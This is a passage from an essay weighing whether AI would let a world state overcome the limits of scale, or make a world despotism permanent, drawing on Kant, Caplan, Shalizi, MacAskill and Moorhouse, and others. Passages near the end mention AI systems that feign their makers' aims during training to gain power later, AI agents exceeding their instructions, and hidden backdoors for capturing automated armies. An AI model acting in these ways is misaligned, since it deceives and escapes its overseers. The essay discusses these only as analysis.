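Scott also describes people changing what the state measures. France taxed houses by their doors and windows because officials could count these from outside and roughly estimate a house's size. Owners responded by building with fewer openings, which Scott says harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

This problem is acute in autocracies. The historian Yuval Harari had argued that AI would turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into their decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) replied that dictators rarely have good information to concentrate, partly because officials adjust the figures on which their careers depend. Machine learning trained on bad figures repeats their errors and can make them worse. If police records exaggerate crime in one district, a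 system trained on them sends more police there, who make more arrests and so appear to confirm the records. Critics in a democracy can expose this feedback loop, but in an autocracy criticism is dangerous and the leaders may never hear of the problem. Farrell later described the article's claims as matters of plausibility, which was a fair description in 2022.

The political scientist Eddie Yang found some evidence that censorship weakens the AI meant to enforce it. People who have lived with censorship for decades avoid saying dangerous things in public, so a model trained on their posts has few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. According to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese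 social media company. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the model was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had been beforehand, and its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people said what they had been holding back. Adding uncensored posts in Chinese from Twitter to the training data helped considerably, but adding more censored posts hardly helped.

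That last result matters a great deal for a world state. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that data from democracies help autocracies build AI for repression. A reader of Farrell's post was reminded of an old joke that, after communism had conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. A repressive world state would have no free country outside it and no uncensored Twitter to learn from. It would inherit an archive of free speech from before its foundation, which would help its censors for a while, but the archive would become less useful as slang and grievances changed.

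Yang and Roberts add that censorship and propaganda in autocracies can also affect AI built in democracies. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media can influence what language models produce through their training data. Free countries may therefore become a less reliable source of information for autocracies, even while free countries still exist.

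These findings are limited as evidence about government. Yang tested censorship, and a state can collect taxes or repair roads without knowing what people privately think of it. China may also be unusual. In the World Values Survey, people in China consistently decline to answer questions about the regime at raised rates, while in most autocracies the rates are not clearly raised. Another of Farrell's readers objected that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 with informants and local reports, and has not needed especially good data about opinion. Not knowing what people think can leave a government more surprised by a revolt, but it does not necessarily make a revolt likely.

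Yang says in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. This is too strong as a general claim, because AI can also learn from what people buy, where they go and whom they meet, which most people find harder to disguise than a social media post. But no amount of observation directly shows how people would behave if they stopped being afraid. A government could try to infer this, but it could check the inference only once fear had lifted, when it would most need to be right.

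A system that picks out dangerous people must set a threshold for suspicion. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a low threshold punishes harmless people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats, and that China has swung between tightening and abrupt loosening as a result. Suppose one person in 100,000 is dangerous, and a system detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless people. In a world of 8.3 billion people, it would flag about 82,000 dangerous people and 8.3 million harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Better AI would improve these numbers. But the proportion would be the same in a country of eight million, so this problem affects predictive policing at any size and does not strengthen Kant's case.

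Bad information can also come from the ruler's own circle. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression raises what the dictator stands to lose, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, and they let him make worse mistakes. The model does not include AI. An AI adviser might break this cycle because it has no career to protect, but not if the ruler had it trained to agree with him.

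### Whose aims a plan should serve

Even a centre with perfect information would have to decide what to do with it. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) explains the difficulty through the work of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who helped invent linear programming. This method finds the best plan when the goal and the limits on resources are both weighted sums. Someone has to supply the weights before the calculation can be run, for instance by saying how many towels are worth giving up for another hundred nappies.

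Shalizi's first point is that, even with the best general methods he knew of, the number of steps needed to compute a plan grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and he generously assumed that a computer could plan for that many variables in a second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place as a separate variable. With a thousand places, the computation would take about 30 billion times as long, or about a thousand years.

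This is a true limit of scale, since under the same rule doubling the number of variables makes the calculation about 11 times longer. Technology also weakens this part of Shalizi's case the most. He estimated that half a century of steady progress in hardware would overcome the factor of 30 billion, and better algorithms could shorten that time. Planners could also divide the problem into parts and ignore most of the connections between them. He notes that each part would then look very much like a firm, so planning this way would move back towards decentralisation.

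Choosing the weights for different goods is a separate problem. A firm can compare towels with nappies by how much money each brings in. A whole economy cannot aim at profit in this way, because money is a claim on goods that other people produce, and the economy would only be increasing its claims on itself. Kantorovich avoided the problem by maximising output in proportions fixed in advance, say three nappies to each towel, but somebody still had to choose those proportions.

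Shalizi argues that neither voters nor a dictator could decide a full economic plan. Such a plan is far too complicated for citizens to judge, and if they vote on a summary, the planning office has to fill in the details, which involve values just as much as the summary does. A dictator has no real preferences about millions of products in thousands of places, so he must leave most of those choices to the same office. Even if everyone agreed on a plan, people can only guess at what they will want, so they need some way to report that they guessed wrong. Markets give them one, through unsold stock as well as prices, although Shalizi stresses that the wishes of the rich count far more in markets than those of the poor.

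More capable AI could do much of this work. It could estimate each citizen's weights, explain a plan in terms that he cares about and pass on his complaints quickly. That would ease the purely mental burden that Shalizi describes. But when a fishing town and a mining town want different things from the same river, knowing more about their wishes would not resolve the conflict. Such conflicts multiply as a state takes in more kinds of people, which is also the disadvantage of size in the economic model of Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore. And whoever settles the details of a plan while carrying it out is both making and executing law, which is despotism by Kant's definition, even if the officials mean well and have excellent computers.

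### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) examines a simulation that runs a central planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies. ("Polycentric" means having several partly independent centres of decision.) The results seem at first to favour the planner. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions, seven groups of people with different needs and 140 firms. Conditions range from normal to shortages of capacity and a disruption of fuel supplies, and simulated attacks interfere with data, transport and administration.

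The planner sees a slightly inaccurate version of what people want. It then works out how much each sector must produce, using the standard equation

x = Ax + d

where x is total output, d is what final users want, and A records how much of each product the other sectors use up. Bread for households requires flour, and flour requires grain, so total output has to exceed what households consume. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The "meta-market" has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, and combines them using 25 different sets of weights.

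The planner won every comparison:

| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 further test economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 extra economies, with a wider range of attacks | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Fuel disruption | 0.106 | 0.303 | 0.257 |

In the fuel disruption, 8 per cent of demand for essential goods went unmet under the planner, compared with 78 per cent under the market and 67 per cent under the meta-market. A search for attacks that would reverse this result found none, but it ran for only 18 steps for each type of economy. It came closest when capacity was short, with a loss of 0.237 for the planner and 0.318 for the meta-market.

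Fernández Salguero acknowledges several reasons why these results prove little. The program assigns its 140 firms to 150 sectors at random and lets no new firms enter, so in a typical economy 61 sectors have no firm, while the planner sets a target for every sector. Market firms do not buy the inputs that the equation requires. The planner has a rule that raises supplies of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand, close to what the scoring rewards, and the markets have no such rule. The scoring also compares the planner's total output with final demand, so it counts goods already used in production, such as bakers' flour, as if they were available to households.

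Two further assumptions bear directly on a world state. The planner receives the true production table and an average of hidden local information, which together make up much of the knowledge that Hayek said no centre could have. The program also fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, whatever the planner does, so the simulation provides no evidence about despotism. Despite the paper's title, it does not test polycentric planning either, because its regions hold no budgets, make no decisions and cannot appeal against their targets. More capable AI does not affect any of this. The simulation does show that solving the equations for a few thousand sectors is easy, which nobody in this debate now needs to dispute.

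### When AI strengthens the regions instead

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the University of Toronto economist Goldfarb considers what AI could do for the people a centre governs. He was replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which AI transfers local knowledge to headquarters. Goldfarb observes that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. In a restaurant chain, central staff know about marketing and supply, while the branches largely follow a manual. If AI makes the centre's skill easy to copy, an independent restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and has less reason to belong to one.

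He adds that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have, and cites a field experiment in which people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also expects these tools to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, a faster start than computers or the internet had. But the number of people who use AI is little evidence of who controls it. Goldfarb's example of Amazon's marketplace has the same weakness, because millions of small sellers make their own decisions there but Amazon sets the terms.

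If Goldfarb is right, a world authority would have more capable subjects, who could check its statistics and manage without its experts. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, this counts as a rise in local autonomy, so the gain from coordination must be larger to guarantee central control an advantage. If the gain is large enough, central control keeps its advantage however capable the regions become.

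Whether AI favours central or regional control should therefore depend on the task. Central control should do better where the knowledge it lacks is local but easy to record and where one region's decision can ruin another's, as with dams along a shared river. Regions should gain where they mainly lacked expertise and can act without much effect on their neighbours, as in running schools or settling land disputes. More capable AI strengthens both the centre and the regions, so it does not settle the question by itself.

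Who has access to AI may matter more than any of this. Goldfarb's forecast depends on several developers continuing to compete and on regulators allowing open models, which people can download and run themselves. He accepts that wide access has dangers, including cyberattacks and advanced weapons. Much the same dangers lead Bostrom to consider a world authority. An authority set up to prevent them would have a strong reason to restrict open models, and its supreme power would let it do so, leaving its subjects with only as much AI as it allowed.

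## The case that AI would make a world despotism permanent

An authority that controlled who could use AI could also use AI to keep itself in power. Kant expected a world despotism to sink into anarchy, apparently because its laws would lose their force at a distance. If AI-enabled administration kept those laws in force, the despotism would continue instead of collapsing.

If AI removed the limits of scale, it would remove only one cause of collapse. Tyrannies much smaller than the world have fallen even though their police could reach every village. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the end of most totalitarian states to war, resistance and failed plans for succession. A world despotism would be permanent only if AI or the absence of other states prevented each of these.

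### Soldiers, officials and hidden opponents

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can desert them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. A single refusal is seldom enough, however. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the leadership replaced him.

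MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could give a dictator an army and police force of drones and robots, all built to follow his orders. He would no longer have to persuade large numbers of people to fire on others. He could also replace officials who might leak a document or delay an arrest with AI. No government has such a force yet. If one did, the size of its territory would matter much less, because a ruler could police another continent by building more machines. Empires often posted soldiers far from home so that they would feel less sympathy for the local people, but a ruler with robots would not need to do this.

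Opponents have also survived by hiding. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help governments find dissenters in vast amounts of data, and perhaps to make lie detection accurate. They add that the same tools could expose people plotting to seize power. But popular anger may have protected people less than it seems. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that even an autocrat must give the public what it wants or fall. Caplan (2008) argues in the *Review of Austrian Economics* that the threat of revolution disciplines dictators much less than Mises thought.

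The record supports Caplan. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. AI that watched ministers and generals would therefore protect a ruler more than AI that watched crowds. But a palace coup often replaces one despot with another, so preventing coups would not necessarily make the despotism last longer.

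### The ruler's death and his successors' loyalty

Every ruler dies, and the next one may want different things. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, treats this as the main weakness of totalitarian states. Caplan observes in extracts he posted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

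Caplan's answer depends on what he calls the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts if it can produce successors who believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. A world state would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no foreign examples to weaken its future leaders' belief. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the problem of succession, and that the most dangerous political trend is movement towards world government.

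Caplan explains the Soviet collapse in a similar way. On Econlib (2010) he argues that Gorbachev's generation were half-hearted communists who were not ruthless enough to keep power, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed. Nobody can test that claim, and the failed coup of August 1991 suggests that his explanation is incomplete, since the men who tried to save the regime lacked reliable troops as well as resolve. North Korea fits his theory better. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice while keeping most of the population cut off from the outside world, all without advanced AI.

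AI might solve the problem of succession more thoroughly. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a regime could build its ideology and aims into an AI system that outlives its founders. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that the regime might keep such a system from drifting by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They compare this with constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy a text without changing it.

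Comparing a saved AI model to a legal or religious text understates what would be new, because the model would preserve the interpreter as well as the words. The readers of a text change over time, and lawyers and priests have found meanings in old words that would have surprised the people who wrote them. With a saved model, a ruler could in effect leave behind a judge who interpreted every law as his most faithful servant would have.

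*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, takes this idea furthest, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend it as the best extended discussion of lock-in. A government could keep many digital copies of a detailed record of its values and use the intact copies to repair damaged ones. AI systems loyal to those values could then apply them to new cases and check each other for drift. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This is a claim about what very advanced AI would make possible, and it assumes that people will have learned how to give AI the values they intend.

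A saved model's knowledge becomes more outdated every year. A model from 2040 would know nothing of an invention or a religious movement from 2090. The regime could let it learn, but then it might come to judge things differently. The regime could instead let newer models learn and have the old one inspect them, but the old model would then have to judge reports about a world it had never seen. Finnveden and his co-authors expect very capable AI to manage this. Nobody has run an institution this way for even a decade, so they base this expectation on reasoning about future systems.

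Longer lives might also help a ruler keep power. In the discussion of *Against immortality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed to the philosopher Anders Sandberg's reply to the fear of immortal dictators, which draws on data about how dictators lose power. Another participant found the data only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from the few dictators who last longest. That objection is a good one for a world state, because there would be only one government, and people could not count on its ruler lasting only as long as the average dictator.

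### Rival states and the wealth they require

Even without AI, a world state would remove two dangers that other countries pose to a despot. The first is invasion, which ended two tyrannies in 1979, when Vietnamese troops drove out Pol Pot and Tanzanian troops drove out Idi Amin. The second is that people can flee. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and the flight of East Germans through it helped to bring down their government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* stresses this second danger, arguing that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

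Kant thought rivals also restrain a despot they never defeat. In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786, 8:120), he says that only the danger of war still moderates despotism. A state must be wealthy to be powerful, and people will not work hard enough to create wealth unless they are free. A poor state has to depend on its people's willingness to defend it, and they will be willing only if they feel free. *Idea for a Universal History* (8:27–28) applies the argument to the Europe of his day. A government that stops its citizens from pursuing their welfare in their own way damages trade, and so weakens itself against other states.

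Kant's example of the opposite case is China, which he says had lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy to fear (8:121). The example is poor, because the Manchus had conquered Beijing less than 150 years before he wrote, but his reasoning does not depend on it. Fang applies that reasoning to a world state, whose ruler would face no outside pressure to leave people the freedom that industry and commerce need. Fang thinks more than trade would be lost, because Kant expected the same freedom to help people become enlightened enough to restrain their rulers.

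Foreign rivals do not always make a government milder. One reader of Caplan's extracts on Econlib objected that a foreign enemy gives a would-be despot his best excuse for emergency powers, and that a world government would have no such excuse. The objection is partly right, since governments have often used war to justify censorship and detention without trial. But they have also used domestic enemies to justify these measures, and a world state could still call its opponents terrorists.

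A more basic problem with Kant's argument is that it requires wealth to come from human work. If AI produced the wealth, a ruler could keep his revenue even if his people stopped working hard. If machines also did the fighting, he would not need his people to be willing to defend the state. Both of Kant's reasons for leaving people free would then fail, even if the world still had many states.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument without using Kant in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think governments and economies have served human interests partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they could not run without people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaced most of that labour, governments would depend on taxing AI profits and have little incentive to ensure that citizens were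 represented. Kulveit and colleagues add that even terrible regimes have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit too. In 1980, striking shipyard workers in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, which they could not have done if nobody had needed their work.

Oil states offer a rough comparison. The Gulf monarchies have long lived mainly on oil revenue, so they have not had to grant their citizens a share of power in return for taxes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that wealth produced with few workers helps to preserve whatever political system is already in place. The effect of AI would probably be stronger, since oil states still need people to run their ministries and guard their borders.

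Competition between states might even have the opposite effect from the one Kant expected. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep humans in charge will eventually be displaced by firms that hand decisions to AI. A government under threat of war would face the same pressure to rely less on its people. A world state would not face that pressure, but it would also have no outside reason to start relying on people again.

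People under such a state would not necessarily be poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be comfortable but no longer influence what happens. Relative disempowerment resembles the paternal government that Kant feared, and it might last longer because fewer people would rebel.

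The case for permanence depends on AI that can do nearly all human work, including research. If new ideas still had to come from free people, a despotism that suppressed such people would grow poorer. That would be dangerous for a ruler with rival states, but a world ruler would have none and could preside over a stagnant economy for a very long time.

### How long "permanent" would be

In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate also implies a very stable government. Even if one were certain to emerge, a 5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years would correspond to a risk of collapse of about 0.3 per cent a year, assuming a constant risk. If one might never emerge, the yearly risk would have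 to be lower still.

A few other values show how demanding permanence is:

| Risk of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.6 per cent | practically none |
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Suppose a despotism faces five separate dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any year. If AI removed four of them, the regime's chance of surviving a century would rise from under 1 per cent to 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving a millennium would still be only 1 in 23,000. To last that long, it would have to suppress every danger, including some nobody had foreseen.

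The yearly risk need not stay constant, however. A regime that survived its first decades might grow steadily safer as it disarmed its opponents and learned from failed revolts, and Finnveden and his co-authors describe a system designed to bring the risk close to zero. Still, predicting a world despotism that lasts a hundred years requires far weaker assumptions than predicting one that lasts a thousand. Nearly everyone alive at the founding of a hundred-year despotism would live under it until they died.

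A world government might also never become totalitarian. A post opposing world government on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy offers a guess that the chance of this happening within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent. It argues that even a small chance should worry people, because the consequences would be catastrophic. Clare likewise considers global domination by a single totalitarian power unlikely.

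### Whom the ruler would have to trust

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would still depend on whoever built, trained and maintained them. MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways someone might capture an automated army, such as a hidden backdoor, secret instructions from an insider, or a cyberattack. The principal-agent problem would then involve a few hundred engineers instead of a million soldiers. A ruler can watch and reward a few hundred people closely, but each of them could do far more damage. Human soldiers usually desert some units before others, while an army that ran on copies of one model might change sides all at once.

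The AI itself might not be loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss systems that pretend to share their makers' aims during training in order to gain power later, and developers already know of AI agents that exceed their instructions. A ruler would therefore have good reason to keep some human soldiers and independent advisers, but each would bring back part of the old risk. Yet a coup by an engineer or by the AI would only change who held absolute power. It would not help the people under it, and might leave them worse off if the new ruler did not need human beings.

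The legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will weaken every kind of state. He calls something "a-legal" when the law cannot classify it as either legal or illegal. An AI agent is not a legal person, he argues, and sanctions neither motivate nor deter it, so legal rules cannot control what it does. His example is AI agents that run on blockchain networks, handle their own money and answer to no particular owner. He expects governments to lose control of such systems as they build them into their basic functions. He says that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democratic ones, which is a more modest claim than saying that AI threatens autocrats in particular.

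Veitch's argument is less troubling for a world despot than for an ordinary government. A court may be unable to find an algorithm guilty, but the police can still arrest the people who run it or cut off its electricity, and a despot would not wait for the law to change. Veitch compares autonomous AI to a market crash or to pollution that blows across borders, which no state can stop alone. A world state would have no borders, and every data centre on Earth would be on its territory. His point about dependence still applies, because a government that cannot run its courts, hospitals and armies without a certain system may not dare to switch it off.

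Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, see two opposite dangers. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society balance each other's power. Very capable AI could help a state watch and control its people until it became a "despotic Leviathan". If AI instead spread quickly to companies, criminals and private groups, it could leave the state too weak to govern, an "absent Leviathan". They trace these effects through three changes AI may bring: taking over decisions that officials used to make with some discretion, reshaping how agencies are organised, and altering how citizens' views reach the government.

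The two Leviathans closely match the despotism and anarchy in Kant's sentence, but Bullock and colleagues treat them as alternatives, whereas Kant expected despotism to decay into anarchy. Their framework also shows that the case for permanence assumes AI strengthens the ruler more than his opponents. If small groups had powerful AI of their own, their attacks on the state could cause the decay that Kant expected to result from distance. The ruler would know this and try to keep advanced AI for himself. If he succeeded, society would have little means left to regain power from the state.

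Error could also destroy a regime that nobody was able to overthrow. A world despotism would still suffer from bad information, untested plans and a ruler surrounded by flatterers, and AI could spread a bad decision everywhere within hours. But even disastrous errors do not always bring down a regime. China's Great Leap Forward, an attempt at rapid collectivisation and industrial growth, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and the Communist Party kept power. From 1961 China bought large amounts of grain from Canada and Australia, but a world state that ruined its harvests would have nobody to buy from. A mistake large enough to end a world despotism might therefore kill a large part of humanity first.

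### Locking in a constitution instead

AI could also help preserve a world republic. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to allow commitments that are much harder to break than today's treaties. Two countries could build a shared agreement into their automated armies in a way that each could verify, or appoint AI systems to enforce it. A world republic might similarly give its security forces a model that refused to cancel an election or arrest a judge. If a president tried to seize power, the forces he commanded would obey the constitution instead of him, and no general could persuade them to do otherwise.

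Who founded the world state would largely determine whether AI fixed a tyranny or a republic in place. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that such a state could arise if a country or coalition became more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or if the major powers agreed to stronger global institutions to manage rapid technological change. Conquest would probably lock in the victor's wishes, while an agreement would at least give several parties a say. In either case, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn, the constitution could last for an extremely long time, with AI to protect it and no competing states.

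A constitution that nobody can change can entrench outdated values. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for writing the rules of national AI models with public participation, argues that a constitution that is too rigid comes to misrepresent its society and loses its legitimacy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen without a tyrant. In its openly speculative scenario, set around 2049, AI systems still allocate resources by the values people originally specified, although human moral views have since changed. Past constitutions illustrate the danger. The United States constitution of 1787 protected the return of escaped slaves, and an army that enforced it perfectly would have kept returning them until someone amended it.

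Kant had already objected to this kind of permanence. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784, 8:38–39), he argues that a church council's oath binding itself to an unchangeable creed would be void, because one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors. He calls an attempt to do so a crime against human nature. He was writing about religious doctrine, but his reason would apply equally to fixing a republic's laws forever.

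A constitution that people remain free to change is harder to lock in than a tyranny. A republic could try to make only its procedures permanent, such as regular elections and the separation of powers, and leave the rest open to change. It would still need a way to change the instructions of its automated forces when the law changed, and a usurper would target that mechanism. He might forge an amendment, or win a legitimate vote and use it to abolish the next one. A tyranny does not need such a mechanism. It can order its machines to refuse all changes and accept the risk that its laws become foolish with age.

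## The case for a global authority with few things to govern

A world state, whether republic or tyranny, would have to govern everything, which causes much of the trouble with size. Rousseau's tiers of officials exist to run the courts, roads and taxes of every district. A body with a single job would need far fewer officials, even if it did that job everywhere. The earth is not considered too big for the Universal Postal Union, which has set common rules for international mail since the 1870s and now covers nearly every country.

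On this view, the scale limit depends on how many people and matters an authority must deal with, and very little on the size of its territory. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, AI may raise K, the number of units a centre can process. Lawmakers can lower N, the number of units it must deal with, by giving it fewer tasks, which requires no new technology.

### Confederations and lists of powers

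In Book IX of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu recommends that small republics form a confederation, which he calls "a society of societies". Each republic stays small enough to govern itself, and together they have the military strength of a monarchy. The common body deals with a handful of members instead of millions of people.

Montesquieu's examples of confederate republics were Holland, Germany and the Swiss leagues, which he says Europe regarded as eternal. French power ended all three between 1795 and 1806, which is evidence of weak defences more than of poor administration. Christopher Wolfe (1977), in *The Confederate Republic in Montesquieu*, doubted that such republics were practicable.

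Americans who opposed the proposed federal constitution cited Montesquieu on the need for small republics. In *The Federalist 9* (1787), Alexander Hamilton answered them by quoting Montesquieu at length on confederate republics. He also rejected the rule that a confederacy may deal only with its member states and never with individuals. His counterexample was ancient Lycia, a league of 23 cities that Montesquieu had called the model of a confederate republic, where the common council appointed every city's judges and magistrates. Hamilton concluded that a confederacy may choose which matters its central authority covers and how far that authority extends, provided that the members keep their own governments. A central body can therefore govern only a few matters and still deal directly with individuals on them.

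James Madison answered the objection about size in *The Federalist 14* (1787) by pointing out how few things the general government would handle. Its jurisdiction would cover only "certain enumerated objects" that concerned every member and that no state could secure alone, and the states would handle the rest. Madison thought this division was practically necessary, because a general government that abolished the states would have to bring them back to preserve itself. In *The Federalist 10* he conceded that a representative with too many electors knows too little about local circumstances, and he again proposed leaving local matters to the states. That essay's better-known argument, that a larger republic contains more factions and so fewer oppressive majorities, has little to do with administration.

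Madison also proposed a physical limit on the size of a republic, which is the distance its representatives can travel and still meet as often as public business requires. He put the United States at about 870 miles from north to south and 750 from the Atlantic to the Mississippi, and he expected new roads and canals to shorten the journeys. Passenger jets brought the whole earth within his limit decades before modern AI.

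Keeping a central government to a short list of powers has proved difficult. The US Congress now regulates wages, medicines and farm output under its power over trade between the states, and the federal government employs about two million civilians. A global AI authority might grow in the same way, since almost any product or public service could come to contain AI.

### Mutual restraint without a world state

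Madison still put a government above the states, but Daniel Deudney, the political scientist whose theory of weapons and scale Wendt borrowed, thinks the world could manage without one. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but block conquest, the usual route to a larger state, because countries can now destroy each other far more easily than conquer each other. He expects a world government to consist of binding restraints that states place on one another while they reduce their nuclear forces and make them slower to use. One measure associated with his book *Bounding Power* (2007) would give a global agency part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons, which it would release only under agreed conditions.

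Deudney calls this kind of order "negarchy", a structure that avoids both anarchy and hierarchy. His article *The Philadelphian system* gives the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as a historical example. The Union then fell into civil war, so the example also shows that such restraints can fail.

An agency holding launch codes would be easier to administer than a full world state because it would deal with nine nuclear-armed states and their arsenals, and would not need local knowledge such as which villages flood. Deudney adds that a world government would have no outside enemies, so it could do without much of an ordinary state's military apparatus.

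Campbell Craig, who favours a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war, objects that a body this limited could not stop a great power from breaking the rules. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* describes the American plans of 1946 for an international agency to inspect and control atomic energy. The agency would have had little to inspect, since only one country had the bomb and it had only a few. But neither Washington nor Moscow would accept the risk that the other might cheat, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99 per cent guarantee insufficient. Giving a global authority few things to govern therefore reduces its work, but it may have to do the remaining work almost perfectly.

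### How many things an AI authority would watch

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can produce them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these processors need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, nearly all of which rely on controlling these chips.

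There is no agreed list of frontier AI developers, but a generous one would probably have no more than twenty names. It would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China.

| What an authority would govern or inspect | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People in a world state (2026) | 8.3 billion |
| Companies that dominate the main steps of chip production (2026) | 5 |
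| Frontier AI developers (2026, rough count) | 10 to 20 |
| Data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts (2023 estimate) | 335 to 1,325 |
| Frontier AI chips (2025 data) | 20.2 million |

A 10-megawatt data centre can run about 10,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The estimate of the number of such sites is old and probably too low, although it also includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Even if the number in 2026 were four times the estimate's upper figure, there would be only one large data centre for every 1.6 million people. The International Atomic Energy Agency already applies safeguards to more than 1,300 nuclear sites.

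A register of 20 million chips would be smaller than Britain's register of cars. The difficulty is finding the chips. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for the physical location of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million.

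The 1946 standard would be very demanding if applied to chips. An authority that had found 99 per cent of them would still be missing about 200,000, enough to fill twenty sites of 10,000 each.

### What the inspectors would do

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000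 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴.

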